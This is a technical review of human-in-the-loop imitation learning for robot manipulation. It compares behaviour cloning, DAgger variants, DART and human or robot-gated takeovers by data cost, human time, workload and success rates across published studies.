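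RECAP, described in *$\pi^{*}_{0.6}$* (Physical Intelligence, 2025), applies reinforcement learning to a large vision-language-action model. It trains the model on demonstrations, the robot's own attempts and corrections together. To tell good actions from bad ones, it estimates each action's advantage, which is the expected result of the action minus the result the policy would normally get from the same state. The model receives this estimate as an extra input, so it can learn from poor actions without treating them as examples to follow.

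Robots trained with RECAP folded laundry in real homes, assembled boxes and made espresso on a professional machine. On some of the hardest tasks, RECAP more than doubled the number of tasks completed per hour and cut the failure rate by about half. These gains can't be credited to the takeovers alone, because RECAP combines three kinds of data.

### Are the robot's own segments worth keeping?

Reinforcement learning needs the robot's segments to learn what its actions lead to, but imitation methods can leave them out. Comparing final success rates doesn't show whether they should, because each method's policy leads to different rollouts and so to different corrections. Mandlekar and colleagues dealt with this by training all three versions of their method on the same datasets. In the rod-and-ring task, the success rates were:

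| Method used to collect the data | Corrections only | All data, unbalanced | All data, half corrections |
|---|---|---|---|
| HG-DAgger | 75% | 80% | 87% |
| All data, unbalanced | 72% | 75% | 85% |
| IWR | 81% | 86% | 87% |

Keeping the robot's segments helped on every dataset, but only by 3 to 5 percentage points. Balancing the data added another 7 points on the first dataset, 10 on the second and 1 on the third. The gain from the segments alone is small compared with the variation between training runs, and all the data came from one operator in simulation. On the coffee-machine task, IWR scored 86% on the data collected with HG-DAgger, compared with 70% for training on corrections only, but that test had no unbalanced version.

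Sirius had less success with unweighted data. Ordinary behaviour cloning performed poorly when trained on everything Sirius had collected, which Liu and colleagues attribute to copying the robot's bad actions. They also found that many of the robot's good rollouts were unnecessary. For a nut-assembly task, they cut over 3,000 rollouts to 500 by discarding those with the fewest interventions first. The policy did at least as well as with the full dataset and took half as long to train. Discarding the rollouts with the most interventions worked less well. The useful robot segments were therefore mostly in rollouts where a person also had to step in.

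Liu, Tao and colleagues (2026) ran the most direct recent test on a real robot in *Pixel-UMI*. They taught a robot with two arms, a torso and a mobile base to fold a cardboard box and to put a jacket on a hanger and hang it up. They trained the first policies on demonstrations by people who did the tasks themselves, wearing grippers and cameras that matched the robot's. They recorded 393 demonstrations for the box and 261 for the jacket, then converted the movements into robot commands.

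This conversion can't recover how hard the person was pressing, which matters for folding cardboard. The first policies averaged 6.8% task progress, a score that gives partial credit for each completed stage. An operator then watched the robot and corrected its mistakes with a virtual-reality controller, until the team had 60 successful rollouts per task. They retrained the policy from scratch, used it to collect 60 more per task, and retrained again.

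The comparison used the same corrected rollouts in three ways. One policy learned from the human demonstrations and the complete rollouts, and another from the demonstrations and only the stretches under human control. A third learned from the complete rollouts of both rounds without the original demonstrations. Each was tested in 20 trials per task, with these average results:

| Training data | Progress after round 1 | Progress after round 2 |
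|---|---|---|
| Demonstrations and full rollouts | 50.7% | 79.8% |
| Demonstrations and interventions only | 47.3% | 69.8% |
| Full rollouts from both rounds, no demonstrations | – | 73.4% |

The corrections account for most of the improvement. Training on interventions alone raised progress by 63 percentage points over two rounds, and including the robot's own segments added another 10. Those segments added only 3 points after the first round, which could easily be chance with 40 trials per condition. It would make sense for their contribution to grow, because a better policy completes more of each rollout correctly and so provides more good actions to copy.

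Pixel-UMI's unusual starting data may also have made the robot's segments more useful. The demonstrations contained estimated commands and images from a person's body, so even a stretch of rollout in which the robot only crossed the room would have added real commands and images from the robot. A team that starts with demonstrations recorded on the robot might gain less from such segments.

All the rollouts ended in success, so the operator had repaired every error in the robot's segments. Those segments still included the errors that led to each takeover, and the training sampled every action equally, but the full rollouts did better. Liu, Tao and colleagues did not test whether removing the last two seconds before each takeover, as in Sirius, would have helped further.

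## How much data each method needs

Papers on robot learning use several units to measure what it takes to teach a robot: whole demonstrations, labelled states, time a person spends at the controls, time a person spends watching, and hours of robot use. A method can need little of one and a lot of another.

Suppose an engineer teaches the mug task with three methods and stops each time at a success rate of 90%. A rollout takes 40 seconds and 300 actions. Behaviour cloning needs 100 demonstrations. DAgger needs 60 robot rollouts, and the person watches each one for safety and then labels it at half speed. Human takeover needs 120 rollouts, with the person in control for 50 actions in each. These imaginary numbers lead to the following costs:

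| Unit | Behaviour cloning | DAgger | Human takeover |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rollouts | 100 | 60 | 120 |
| Labelled states | 30,000 | 18,000 | 6,000 |
| Human control | 67 minutes | None | 13 minutes |
| All human time, including watching and labelling | 67 minutes | 120 minutes | 80 minutes |
| Robot time | 67 minutes | 40 minutes | 80 minutes |

If the engineer has 70 minutes and the limit covers all human time, only behaviour cloning fits. If the limit covers robot time, DAgger also fits and uses the least. If it covers only the time a person spends controlling the robot, all three methods fit, and takeover uses a fifth as much as behaviour cloning. A DART demonstration takes about as long as an ordinary one, or slightly longer if the noise slows the person down. The table leaves out the time for resetting the scene and retraining the policy, which DAgger and takeover do after every round.

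The gap between control time and total time can be large. In the user study for *ThriftyDAgger* (2021), which introduced a robot-gated method, ten people also used HG-DAgger to supervise three simulated robots inserting pegs. On average, they controlled a robot for 533 seconds of a 793-second session, so counting only control time would leave out a third of the session. Part of that third came from the simulator taking longer when it showed all three robots. But someone supervising a single robot would probably spend a larger share of the time watching.

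### Counting whole rollouts

*Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?* (Foster, Block and Misra, 2024) shows that, despite the quadratic bound, behaviour cloning does not in general need far more data than DAgger on long tasks if data is counted in annotated rollouts. An annotated rollout is either a demonstration or a robot rollout in which the teacher labels every state.

They work with rewards instead of costs. The return is the total reward from one rollout, R is its maximum, and J(π) is now the expected return, so higher is better. Let ρ be the probability that the policy disagrees with the teacher at least once during a rollout. A rollout without any disagreement earns what the teacher would have earned, and a rollout with one loses at most R. So:

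J(π*) − J(π) ≤ R × ρ

Behaviour cloning never sees the robot's own rollouts, but the teacher's demonstrations are enough to estimate ρ if the teacher and the policy are both deterministic. They then follow the same path until their first disagreement, so the chance of a disagreement is the same whichever is in control.

Older analyses bounded the error at a single step and multiplied it by T to cover the whole rollout. Foster and colleagues avoid this factor by training with the log loss, which is the negative logarithm of the probability that the policy gives to the teacher's action. If the learner chooses among |Π| possible policies and has n demonstrations, then with probability at least 1 − δ:

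J(π*) − J(π) ≤ 8R × log(2|Π|/δ) / n

The length of the task now affects the number of demonstrations needed only through R and the number of candidate policies. If the only reward is 1 for hanging the mug, a slower version of the task with ten times as many steps needs no more demonstrations, unless it needs a more complex policy. If every step can earn 1, R equals T and the number of demonstrations grows linearly with T, as it does for DAgger.

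The bound is too loose to predict how many demonstrations a real task needs. With R = 100, a million candidate policies and δ = 5%, it comes to about 14,000/n for n demonstrations. It therefore guarantees nothing at 100 demonstrations, and it takes 1,400 to guarantee an average return within 10 of the teacher's.

Foster and colleagues also construct a problem with two states, two actions and two candidate policies. The teacher recovers easily from mistakes in this problem, yet every method, including those that can query the teacher, loses at least a constant times T/n. Therefore, no interactive method can improve on behaviour cloning for every type of policy.

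The result requires that one of the candidate policies match the teacher exactly and that the same parameters be used at every step of the task. If each step has its own separate policy, DAgger can still need fewer rollouts, though Foster and colleagues note that virtually all practical work shares parameters. If the teacher's choices are partly random, the number of rollouts needed can grow quadratically with T, but this affects interactive methods too. If no candidate matches the teacher, the guarantee for behaviour cloning can again weaken as the task gets longer. This fits the earlier simulations, in which DAgger had its clearest advantage when the policy was too simple to copy the teacher.

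Interaction can also help for reasons unrelated to the length of the task. In one two-step example, the teacher's first action follows a very complex pattern, but any mistake is easy to correct at the second step. A method that uses only demonstrations has to learn the pattern, which can require arbitrarily many demonstrations. DAgger can instead learn the correction from a few rollouts.

To test the theory, the researchers trained policies with the same design as their neural-network teachers. In a simulated walking task and an Atari game, the gap between the policy's performance and its teacher's did not grow as the task got longer. The gap did grow in a task that involved closing brackets in the right order, because longer sequences required a more complex policy.

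The result is not very informative for policies that output joint positions, because these differ slightly from the teacher in almost every rollout and ρ is close to 1. Their errors can grow exponentially, as the section on DART explained. *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous* (Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie, 2025) proves that this can happen even if small disturbances die out on their own. Exceptions include cases where the policy uses more than the current state, as in action chunking, or where the demonstrations are spread out enough, which DART's noise can help achieve.

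### Counting single labels

Annotating a rollout for DAgger takes a lot of work, because the person has to label every state in it, including many that are almost identical. Li and Zhang (2024), in *Interactive and Hybrid Imitation Learning*, count individual labels rather than annotated rollouts. Their algorithm, STAGGER, runs the current policy, asks the teacher for the right action in one random state from the rollout, and updates the policy before the next rollout.

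Let μ be the recovery cost, now measured in lost reward, and B the number of candidate policies. After N labels, and leaving out constants, STAGGER's return falls short of the teacher's by at most:

μT × log(B) / N

A label given on request may cost more than one recorded during a demonstration. If it costs C times as much, the price of N requested labels would buy CN demonstration labels, or CN/T complete demonstrations. Putting this number into the bound from Foster and colleagues gives behaviour cloning a shortfall of at most:

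RT × log(B) / (CN)

The bound for behaviour cloning is therefore R/(μC) times the bound for STAGGER. Interaction has the better guarantee when C is well below R/μ.

Suppose the return R is 100 and the teacher loses at most μ = 5 of it when putting a tilted mug right, so R/μ = 20. If a requested label costs four times as much as a demonstration label, STAGGER's bound is a fifth of behaviour cloning's. If it costs forty times as much, behaviour cloning's bound is half of STAGGER's. Now suppose the mug can fall where the arm cannot reach it, so one wrong action can lose the whole return. Then μ = 100 and R/μ = 1. Li and Zhang assume that a requested label costs at least as much as a demonstration label, so interaction has no advantage in this case, even if the two cost the same.

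This calculation compares two upper bounds without their constants, so 20 is only a rough guide. The proof assumes that the teacher always gives the same action in a given state, that the candidate policies include one identical to the teacher's, and that the robot chooses among separate actions rather than continuous movements.

This analysis does not count robot time, which matters a great deal for a real arm. On the mug task, STAGGER would need 10,000 rollouts, or 111 hours of robot time, to collect 10,000 labels. With C = 4, the same labelling budget would yield 133 demonstrations, which take about an hour and a half.

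Human takeover needs far fewer rollouts because each one can supply a stretch of consecutive labels. Li and Zhang note that a short stretch of corrections may take less effort than a separate request for each label in it, but they leave this effort out of their model, so the threshold R/μ does not show when takeover is worth it. Neighbouring states in a takeover are similar, so 50 labels from one takeover probably improve a policy less than 50 from different rollouts.

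Li and Zhang tested STAGGER on four simulated robots, with rollouts of 1,000 steps and neural networks as teachers. With half as many labels, it matched or beat behaviour cloning on several of them. It saved fewer labels on the easier tasks, Ant and Hopper. On Walker, asking the teacher for labels still looked worthwhile when each requested label was counted as three demonstration labels.

These teachers answered every request instantly and correctly. The students in the object-pushing study labelled at half speed, and their labels produced worse policies than demonstrations did. For a human teacher, C would have to account for the extra time and the lower accuracy.

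Teams usually begin with demonstrations and add corrections later. Li and Zhang show why this can take much less teacher effort than either source alone. In their example, a walker follows a path along a cliff edge, where a wrong step is fatal. Occasionally the walker ends up on a safe slope, where a wrong step leads to a rest area, and a walker who doesn't know the way out stays there. The teacher never enters the rest area, so the demonstrations don't show how to leave it. A learner trained only on labels it requests from the teacher keeps falling off the cliff early in training, before it has seen much of the path. Demonstrations that cover the path, followed by a few labels requested in the rest area, solve both problems.

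The combination also worked on the simulated bodies. With each requested label counted as two demonstration labels, a suitable mix of the two gave better results than either source alone for the same total.

### A hundred demonstrations or a hundred corrected rollouts

Ai and colleagues made the broadest comparison on real robots. Their system, I3L, combines the touch-triggered leader arms with repeated retraining. The comparison covered two tasks in simulation, two on a single real arm, and four on a real robot with two arms, a torso and a wheeled base.

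Each base policy learned from 100 demonstrations, or 75 for the strawberry task. The researchers then trained one new policy with 100 additional demonstrations and another with 100 corrected rollouts. They collected the corrected rollouts in four rounds of 25, retrained the policy after each round, and used only the stretches under human control, as in HG-DAgger. The success rates were:

| Task | Base policy | 100 more demonstrations | 100 corrected rollouts |
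|---|---|---|---|
| Put strawberries in a bowl (simulated) | 53.2% | 55.6% | 92.8% |
| Open a fridge and pick up a radio (simulated) | 39.6% | 30.4% | 90.0% |
| Hang a mug | 24% | 68% | 92% |
| Insert a peg | 28% | 48% | 92% |
| Prepare breakfast bowls | 4% | 76% | 96% |
| Put books in a basket | 12% | 52% | 92% |
| Put popcorn in a microwave | 20% | 80% | 100% |
| Turn on a radio | 24% | 56% | 96% |
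| Average | 25.6% | 58.3% | 93.9% |

The extra demonstrations raised the average by 32.7 percentage points, while the corrected rollouts raised it by 68.3. The corrected rollouts also contained fewer human labels, because the robot carried out part of each one. Their advantage is therefore larger per labelled state, or per minute of human control, than the table shows.

The results are less favourable when measured in human time or computation. A person had to watch each corrected rollout from start to finish, and Ai and colleagues did not measure the total time this took. The four rounds also required four training runs. For the large pretrained policy on the two-armed robot, each run took about seven hours on eight H100 processors.

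The simulated tasks probably overstate the benefit of human corrections. A person decided when to take over, but a motion planner with access to the simulator's internal state carried out the correction. The planner had also supplied the demonstrations, and 100 more hardly helped on the strawberry task and may have made the fridge policy worse. Corrected rollouts beat extra demonstrations by an average of 48 points in simulation, compared with 31 points on the six real tasks, where people provided all the demonstrations and corrections.

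The researchers tested each policy in 25 rollouts on the real robots. For the mug, the breakfast bowls and the popcorn, the two policies were only five or six successes apart, and a gap that small could be chance on any one task. Chance is much less likely to explain why the policy trained on corrected rollouts did better on all eight tasks.

### One batch or four rounds

The policies trained on corrections had another advantage, because the teacher could respond to the new policy's mistakes after each round. To measure how much this helped, Ai and colleagues also collected 100 corrected rollouts in a single batch, with the base policy unchanged throughout. They did this in simulation with four training methods:

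| Training method | Fridge, one batch | Fridge, four rounds | Strawberries, one batch | Strawberries, four rounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HG-DAgger: demonstrations and human corrections | 80.0% | 90.0% | 89.2% | 92.8% |
| Sirius: corrections weighted at 50%, actions just before a takeover removed | 73.2% | 71.6% | 76.0% | 78.8% |
| Behaviour cloning on all data | 79.2% | 88.0% | 14.8% | 10.8% |
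| Residual policy: a correction added to the unchanged base policy | 21.6% | 19.6% | 45.2% | 46.8% |

A single batch of HG-DAgger corrections did far better than 100 extra demonstrations, which gave 30.4% on the fridge task and 55.6% on the strawberry task. Retraining between rounds added 10 points on the fridge task and 3.6 on the strawberry task. Most of the gain over demonstrations therefore came from the corrections themselves, at least in simulation. Ai and colleagues did not repeat this comparison on the real robots.

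A gain of 3.6 points is too small to mean much, because each figure comes from a single training run. The researchers tested every simulated policy with five random seeds, but this measures only the variation between test rollouts. Results can change a lot from one training run to the next. For example, Sirius scored 78.8% on the strawberry task after two rounds, 37.6% after three and 78.8% after four.

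With some methods, training on the corrections made the policy worse. Behaviour cloning on all data scored 10.8% on the strawberries, compared with 53.2% for the base policy. The residual policy scored lower than the base policy on both tasks. Ai and colleagues suggest that behaviour cloning copied the robot's own bad actions, and that some corrections were too large for the residual policy to learn. The residual policy in CR-DAgger, which did well on books and belts, had smaller corrections to learn because the original policy kept running while the teacher pushed the arm.

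Copying all the data did work on the fridge task, and complete rollouts also gave Liu, Tao and colleagues their best results with Pixel-UMI. The fridge policy was a large pretrained model, while the strawberry policy was a much smaller network trained only on data for its own task. Pretraining may have made the fridge policy less sensitive to bad examples, but this experiment can't confirm that because the tasks also differed.

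### How much human control the later rounds need

As the I3L policies improved, people took over less. Averaged over the eight tasks, takeovers per rollout fell by 63% between the first and fourth rounds. The intervention share, the fraction of execution time under human control, fell by 70%, and the time under human control per rollout fell by 72%.

The remaining corrections clustered around the hardest steps. In the book task, people soon had little to correct when the robot picked up the books, but in the fourth round they still had to help it grasp the basket with both hands. Later rounds therefore add data mostly on the steps the robot still gets wrong, which may explain some of the advantage over extra demonstrations. In a new demonstration, people spend as much time on the steps the robot has already mastered as on the others.

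A person supervising the robot has to watch the whole task, even when they control the robot for less of it. The tasks on the two-armed robot took about 83 seconds on average. If a person controls the robot for 20 of those seconds in the first round, a 72% drop leaves about 6 seconds of control in the fourth. The person still has to watch for the other 77 seconds but provides only 6 seconds of new labels, so each label takes more human time as the policy improves.

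Ai and colleagues also checked whether the decline depended on the teacher. Three people from their laboratory, two experienced with remote control and one a novice, taught the mug task to the real arm. Each did about 25 practice rollouts, then collected three rounds of 25 rollouts and trained a separate policy from the same starting point. The cumulative intervention share fell for all three, from 16.1% to 11.8%, from 34.6% to 19.9% and from 16.4% to 14.7%.

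Each of these figures includes the earlier rounds, which hides part of the change. If the rollouts stayed about the same length, the three people's intervention rates averaged roughly 10%, 13% and 14% over the second and third rounds combined. The person who had intervened most at first was then close to the other two.

This small study reports interventions but not how well the three final policies worked without help. The intervention share can fall because the policy has improved or because the teacher has become more tolerant of mistakes. The dataset also excludes failed attempts, so the figures do not include the time people spent on them.

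### Other comparisons at equal budgets

In *RaC*, Hu, Wu and colleagues (2025) matched datasets by the number of video frames recorded under human control. When taking over, teachers had to back the robot up to a familiar state before completing the failed step, and the rollout ended once they had completed it. In the mug task, the teacher would pull the tilted mug away from the peg before trying again.

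Backing up is often easier to learn than rescuing the task from an unfamiliar position, because the robot can return to any of many earlier states and needs less precision. It also lets the robot try again. If each attempt at hanging a mug succeeds half the time and the robot can make three attempts, it fails one time in eight.

RaC was at least twice as data-efficient as full demonstrations at hanging a shirt, the only real-world task with a large set of extra demonstrations. With the same amount of human data, HG-DAgger did better than full demonstrations but not as well as RaC. The data budget did not count time spent watching the robot. It also did not count rollouts that the robot completed without help, though these were added to the training set.

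Hu and colleagues also report a tenfold saving, but it is based on a comparison with other laboratories' results. RaC reached 78.3% on the shirt task with 5 hours of data, while the earlier ALOHA Unleashed project needed about 89 hours to reach 75%. The two projects used different robots and policies, and the 89 hours are an estimate that assumes one minute per demonstration.

A simulated assembly task helps explain why ordinary takeovers did less well. Without the rule about backing up, the intervention data contained three to ten times as many frames of pushing ahead as of backing up. With the rule, the ratio was between one and two. Ending the rollout after the takeover also helped. Hu and colleagues suspect that when a rollout continues after human help, it enters later steps from states the policy would rarely reach by itself.

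How much corrections help also depends on what the teacher can do. Wu and colleagues tested RoboCopilot in simulation with a trained policy in place of the human. Corrections led to higher success than the same number of full demonstrations and took fewer steps under the teacher's control. But the substitute teacher could neither give sophisticated corrections nor seek out the robot's weak points, so a skilled person may help more than these tests suggest.

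The input device also affects how long corrections take. In *Human-Robot Copilot for Data-Efficient Imitation Learning* (2026), people corrected the same starting policy over the same number of rollouts using a keyboard, a virtual-reality controller or a leader arm linked to the robot. Collecting corrections took much less time than recording complete demonstrations, and the leader arm was the fastest of the three devices. The time per correction measured with one device may therefore not apply to another.

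### DART and the missing comparison

Evidence on how much data DART saves is more mixed. Zhang and colleagues also tested their single batch of noisy and clean demonstrations on a simulated tool-hanging task. The noise improved policies that already used action chunking when they were trained on 50 demonstrations.

*Revisiting Open-Loop Execution in Robotics* (2026) reports less encouraging results from a test with a scripted teacher whose actions depended on earlier events as well as the current state. Noise improved success with some settings but not others, and it did not consistently help policies that used new observations more often instead of executing long action sequences. The paper does not treat this as a clean test, because a policy given recent history is also given the effects of the noise, which can hide the teacher's intent.

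No published study appears to have compared takeover, DAgger and DART with people teaching the same task. Kelly and colleagues came closest when they compared takeover, DAgger and behaviour cloning on a car. DART matched DAgger in simulation, where the teachers were programs, but its tests with human teachers compared it only with behaviour cloning.

All these studies include behaviour cloning, but comparing each method's gain over it is a poor way to rank the others. Across I3L's six real-robot tasks, the advantage of 100 corrected rollouts over 100 demonstrations ranged from 20 points on the breakfast and popcorn tasks to 44 points on the peg task, even though the same research group ran them all on similar equipment. Differences between studies could easily be larger than the differences between DAgger, DART and takeover.

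## What each method asks of the person

Time in control and time watching are only part of what a method asks of the person. Someone supervising the robot also puts off other work, and has a second or two to see why the mug is about to miss the peg. The number of switches between robot and human control, the mental workload and the skill required therefore matter too. Workload takes a questionnaire to measure, but the methods differ clearly on the rest:

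| Method | Time in control | Time watching | Switches | Skill required |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Behaviour cloning | Whole demonstrations | None | None | Doing the task by remote control |
| DAgger, with the policy in full control | None | Every rollout, plus time to label each state | None | Judging the right action without feeling its effect |
| DART | Whole demonstrations | None | None | Doing the task while noise disturbs the arm |
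| Human-gated takeover | Short stretches | Every rollout | Two per takeover, when the person chooses | Spotting trouble early and recovering from it |
| Robot-gated takeover | Short stretches | Little, if the requests are reliable | Two per request, when the robot chooses | Understanding an unfamiliar situation quickly and recovering from it |

DAgger's labelling is tiring as well as inaccurate. In *Query-Efficient Imitation Learning for End-to-End Autonomous Driving*, Zhang and Cho (2016) argue that constant labelling soon exhausts a person, which limits the number of rounds. They did not measure this, because their teacher was a program. Nobody appears to have measured people's workload with DART.

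Hoque, Balakrishna and colleagues (2021), in *LazyDAgger*, combine two of these costs in a formula:

burden = L × C + D

C is the number of switches in either direction, and D is the number of actions the person performs. L is the time one switch takes, measured in actions, including the time to stop other work, get to the controls and understand what the robot is doing. The total, CL + D, is 20L + 20 for ten takeovers of two actions each and 4L + 20 for two takeovers of ten actions each. If a switch takes as long as five actions, the totals are 120 and 40.

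The formula does not count the effort of watching the robot. A teacher using HG-DAgger is already watching, so L is small and the burden seems low, even though the person can do little else. It would seem lower still in I3L's later rounds, when people took over less. Robot-gated methods free the person to do other work, but this makes each switch more burdensome.

### Measuring mental workload

The usual measure of workload is the NASA Task Load Index (NASA-TLX), a questionnaire that Sandra Hart and Lowell Staveland published in 1988. After a task, people rate its mental demand, physical demand, time pressure, effort and frustration, and how well they think they did. Each rating runs from 0 to 100, and a higher performance rating means the person thinks they did worse.

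In the weighted version, people also compare the six items in pairs and choose the one in each pair that contributed more to their workload. There are 15 pairs, and an item's weight is the number of times the person chose it. Suppose a teacher gives these answers after correcting a robot:

| Item | Rating | Weight | Rating × weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mental demand | 70 | 5 | 350 |
| Effort | 60 | 4 | 240 |
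| Time pressure | 50 | 3 | 150 |
| Frustration | 40 | 2 | 80 |
| Performance | 30 | 1 | 30 |
| Physical demand | 20 | 0 | 0 |

The products add up to 850, and dividing by 15 gives a workload of about 57. The plain average of the ratings is only 45. The weighted score is higher because the items that mattered most to this person also had the highest ratings. The ratings are impressions, and two people can rate the same work quite differently, so studies often have each person try every method and compare that person's scores across methods.

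### Blending the person's commands with the policy's

HG-DAgger gives the teacher full control during a correction, including over movements the policy was already getting right. BlenDAgger, by Smith and colleagues, mixes the two commands instead:

executed action = (1 − α) × human action + α × policy action

The person has full control when α = 0, and the policy has full control when α = 1. The program calculates α separately for horizontal movement, vertical movement and rotation, because people rarely steer all three at once.

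Each α depends on three quantities. S is the similarity of the two commands, which is 1 if they point the same way, 0 if they are at right angles and −1 if they are opposed. C is the policy's confidence, from 0 to 1, which falls as the robot's observations become less like the training data. M is how hard the person pushes the control, from 0 to 1. The program then computes:

target α = f(S, M) × f(C, M)

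f(w, M) = 1 / (1 + e^(−10(w − M − 0.5)))

Suppose the policy's confidence is 0.9 and the teacher pushes gently, with M = 0.3. If both commands point the same way, the two factors are 0.88 and 0.73, so α is 0.64 and the policy keeps most of the control. If the teacher pushes at right angles to the policy's command, the first factor is almost zero and the teacher takes over. Pushing as hard as possible also brings α close to zero, even when the commands point the same way.

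Each new α is halfway between the previous value and the target, to avoid a jolt. If the policy has full control and the target drops to zero, α goes from 1 to 0.5, 0.25 and 0.125 over three steps. Smith and colleagues applied the same smoothing at the start of HG-DAgger's takeovers, so the comparison tests the blending rather than the smoothing.

They collected five rounds of corrections with each method, and two experienced teachers, both authors of the paper, did the correcting. The policies then worked without help:

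| Task | HG-DAgger | BlenDAgger |
|---|---|---|
| Put a can in a cupboard (real robot) | 40% | 70% |
| Scoop almonds into a bag (real robot) | 15% | 50% |
| Prepare coffee (simulated) | 19% | 27% |
| Thaw food in a microwave (simulated) | 5% | 12% |
| Pick up an object and put it away (simulated) | About 90% | About 90% |

BlenDAgger's real-robot gains of 30 and 35 percentage points come from 20 test rollouts per policy, with 14 successes against 8 on the can task and 10 against 3 on the almond task. BlenDAgger was also ahead after every earlier round on both tasks, so chance is a less likely explanation. But the teachers had designed BlenDAgger and could feel which method they were using, which could have biased the comparison.

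The formula for α seems to matter less than the blending itself. In the coffee task, a fixed α of 0.5 gave 15% success after three rounds, compared with 5% for HG-DAgger and 27% for the full BlenDAgger method. The formula mainly makes the robot more responsive. The robot's movement typically came close to the teacher's command within 0.20 seconds with BlenDAgger, compared with 0.15 seconds with HG-DAgger and 1.15 seconds with the fixed α.

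Blending also changes the data, because the policy trains on the blended action rather than the person's command. The robot's movements changed 57% less abruptly at the start and end of corrections, and the corrections were 14% closer to movements already in the training data. Smith and colleagues think both changes may have helped the policy.

### What 14 novices found

Smith and colleagues then tested BlenDAgger with 14 people who had little or no experience of controlling a robot arm. Each person worked on one of the two real tasks and used both methods, in varying order. Over four sets of five trials, they corrected the original policy and one that the researchers had already improved with expert data. After each set, they filled in the weighted NASA-TLX and rated statements, including one about whether they knew when the robot needed correcting.

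The researchers report Bayes factors, which compare how well two hypotheses predict the data. A factor of 3 means the data are three times as likely if the methods differ as they are if the methods do not. Smith and colleagues treat values between 1/3 and 3 as inconclusive.

BlenDAgger shortened successful trials (Bayes factor 13.3) and reduced the number of steps on which people intervened (Bayes factor 20.5). The study found no difference in workload, but the evidence was too weak to show that the workload was the same (Bayes factor 0.54). The recorded movements were smoother, but there was evidence that people did not notice a difference (Bayes factor 0.26).

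The novices' corrections were less useful than the experts'. BlenDAgger beat HG-DAgger in three of the four comparisons, but both methods improved the policies less than they had with expert data. On the almond task, training on the novices' HG-DAgger corrections reduced full success to zero in both rounds. The novices used a 3D mouse and the experts a virtual-reality controller, so the device may explain part of the gap. The study also did not test novices correcting a policy trained on their own earlier data.

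BlenDAgger still requires the person to watch the robot and decide when to step in.

### Requests based on predicted disagreement

Zhang and Cho's SafeDAgger uses a classifier, a second neural network, to decide when the teacher should take over. The classifier predicts whether the policy's action would differ too much from the teacher's. The program trains it by comparing the two actions in states for which the teacher's action is already recorded. Once trained, the classifier needs only the camera image, as processed by the policy's network.

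Zhang and Cho tested this in a racing simulator, with a rule-based program as the teacher. Steering ran from −1 to 1, and a state counted as unsafe if the policy's steering differed from the teacher's by more than 0.05, which was true of about a fifth of the initial training examples. When the classifier flagged a state as unsafe, the teacher drove, and only flagged states were added to the training data.

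Even a policy trained only on demonstrations completed all the test laps this way. The teacher drove 7% of the time on an empty track and 11% in traffic. After three rounds of SafeDAgger, the policy drove the test tracks perfectly by itself. A person would need some warning before taking the wheel, so the researchers also trained a classifier to predict, one second ahead, when the policy and the teacher would disagree. The results were similar.

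If the classifier misses a dangerous state, the policy keeps driving and the car may crash. The missed state also stays out of the data for the next policy and classifier, so the same gap can persist. Zhang and Cho explicitly assume a good classifier in their safety argument.

SafeDAgger can also switch control back and forth. Suppose the threshold is 0.30 and the predicted disagreement wavers between 0.28 and 0.32. The person gets control, loses it a moment later and then gets it back. LazyDAgger prevents this with a lower threshold for returning control to the policy, say 0.10. While the person is steering, it measures the actual difference between the person's action and the policy's instead of relying on the classifier. It also adds noise to the person's actions, as DART does.

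In three simulated movement tasks with programmed teachers, LazyDAgger cut switches by 46% to 79% compared with SafeDAgger. This did not always reduce the total burden, because its interventions could be longer. On the four-legged Ant task, LazyDAgger had the lower burden only if a switch took more time than 7.6 actions.

Hoque and colleagues also had a person help a real robot smooth, align and fold a piece of fabric. They used the two methods' rules for switching but did not retrain the policy. Over ten trials each, the results were:

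| Rule for switching | Successes | Switches | Human actions | Trials with a missed request |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SafeDAgger | 2 | 53 | 34 | 3 |
| LazyDAgger | 8 | 21 | 43 | 2 |

If a switch takes as long as five actions, the burden is 299 for SafeDAgger and 148 for LazyDAgger. LazyDAgger did better because it kept the person in control long enough to get past the difficult step. It used the same trigger for requesting help as SafeDAgger, and both of its failures happened because the robot never requested help.

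### Novelty, risk and a budget for requests

ThriftyDAgger uses two other triggers because a small disagreement can ruin a grasp, while a large one can be harmless when the arm is moving through open space.

The first is novelty. The program trains five versions of the policy on different samples of the data and measures how much their actions vary. They tend to agree in familiar states and differ in unfamiliar ones. But a familiar state can still be difficult, such as a mug handle a centimetre from the peg, so the program also estimates risk:

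risk = 1 − estimated chance that the policy will complete the task from here

Another network learns the chance of success from recorded attempts, counting later successes slightly less. The robot requests help when either novelty or risk is above its threshold. It takes back control only when the person's action is close to the policy's and the risk is below the median risk of earlier states.

The engineer sets a budget for requests, and the program derives the thresholds from it. With a budget of 1%, each threshold is the value that 1% of previously visited states exceed. In a simulated task where the robot threaded a ring over a cylinder, novelty triggered a switch on 1.15% of steps and risk on 0.79%. The budget does not measure danger, so if the policy is failing in a tenth of all states, a 1% budget leaves many of those states below the thresholds.

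If the robot doesn't request help, it carries on until it finishes the task or runs out of time. During training on the ring task, the robot and the person together completed 76 of 86 episodes with ThriftyDAgger. With HG-DAgger, where the person watched throughout, they completed all 83. Some of ThriftyDAgger's ten failures could also be due to returning control to the robot too soon.

The trained ThriftyDAgger policy did better when it could still ask for help, and HG-DAgger's did better with a person watching. Both succeeded in all 20 trials, while SafeDAgger succeeded in 17 and LazyDAgger in 11. A result of 20 successes in 20 trials is still compatible with a failure rate as high as 14%.

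Without help, ThriftyDAgger's policy succeeded in 73 of 100 trials and HG-DAgger's in 57. *ThriftyDAgger* presents this as evidence that the moments when the robot requested help were at least as informative as those a person chose. But ThriftyDAgger collected about 2.4 times as many human actions during the interactive rounds, so the extra data may explain much of the difference.

The user study with three simulated robots tested whether requests make it easier to supervise several at once. The ten participants, some with no knowledge of robotics or AI, used four methods on the ring task. With the robot-gated methods, they played a card-matching game until a chime called them to a robot. With HG-DAgger, they watched all three robots and did not play. The averages were:

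| Measure | HG-DAgger | SafeDAgger | LazyDAgger | ThriftyDAgger |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Interventions | 10.6 | 22.1 | 10.0 | 7.9 |
| Seconds in control | 533 | 448 | 415 | 365 |
| Tasks the robots completed | 5.1 | 3.0 | 5.1 | 9.2 |
| Card pairs found | – | 17.7 | 20.9 | 33.0 |

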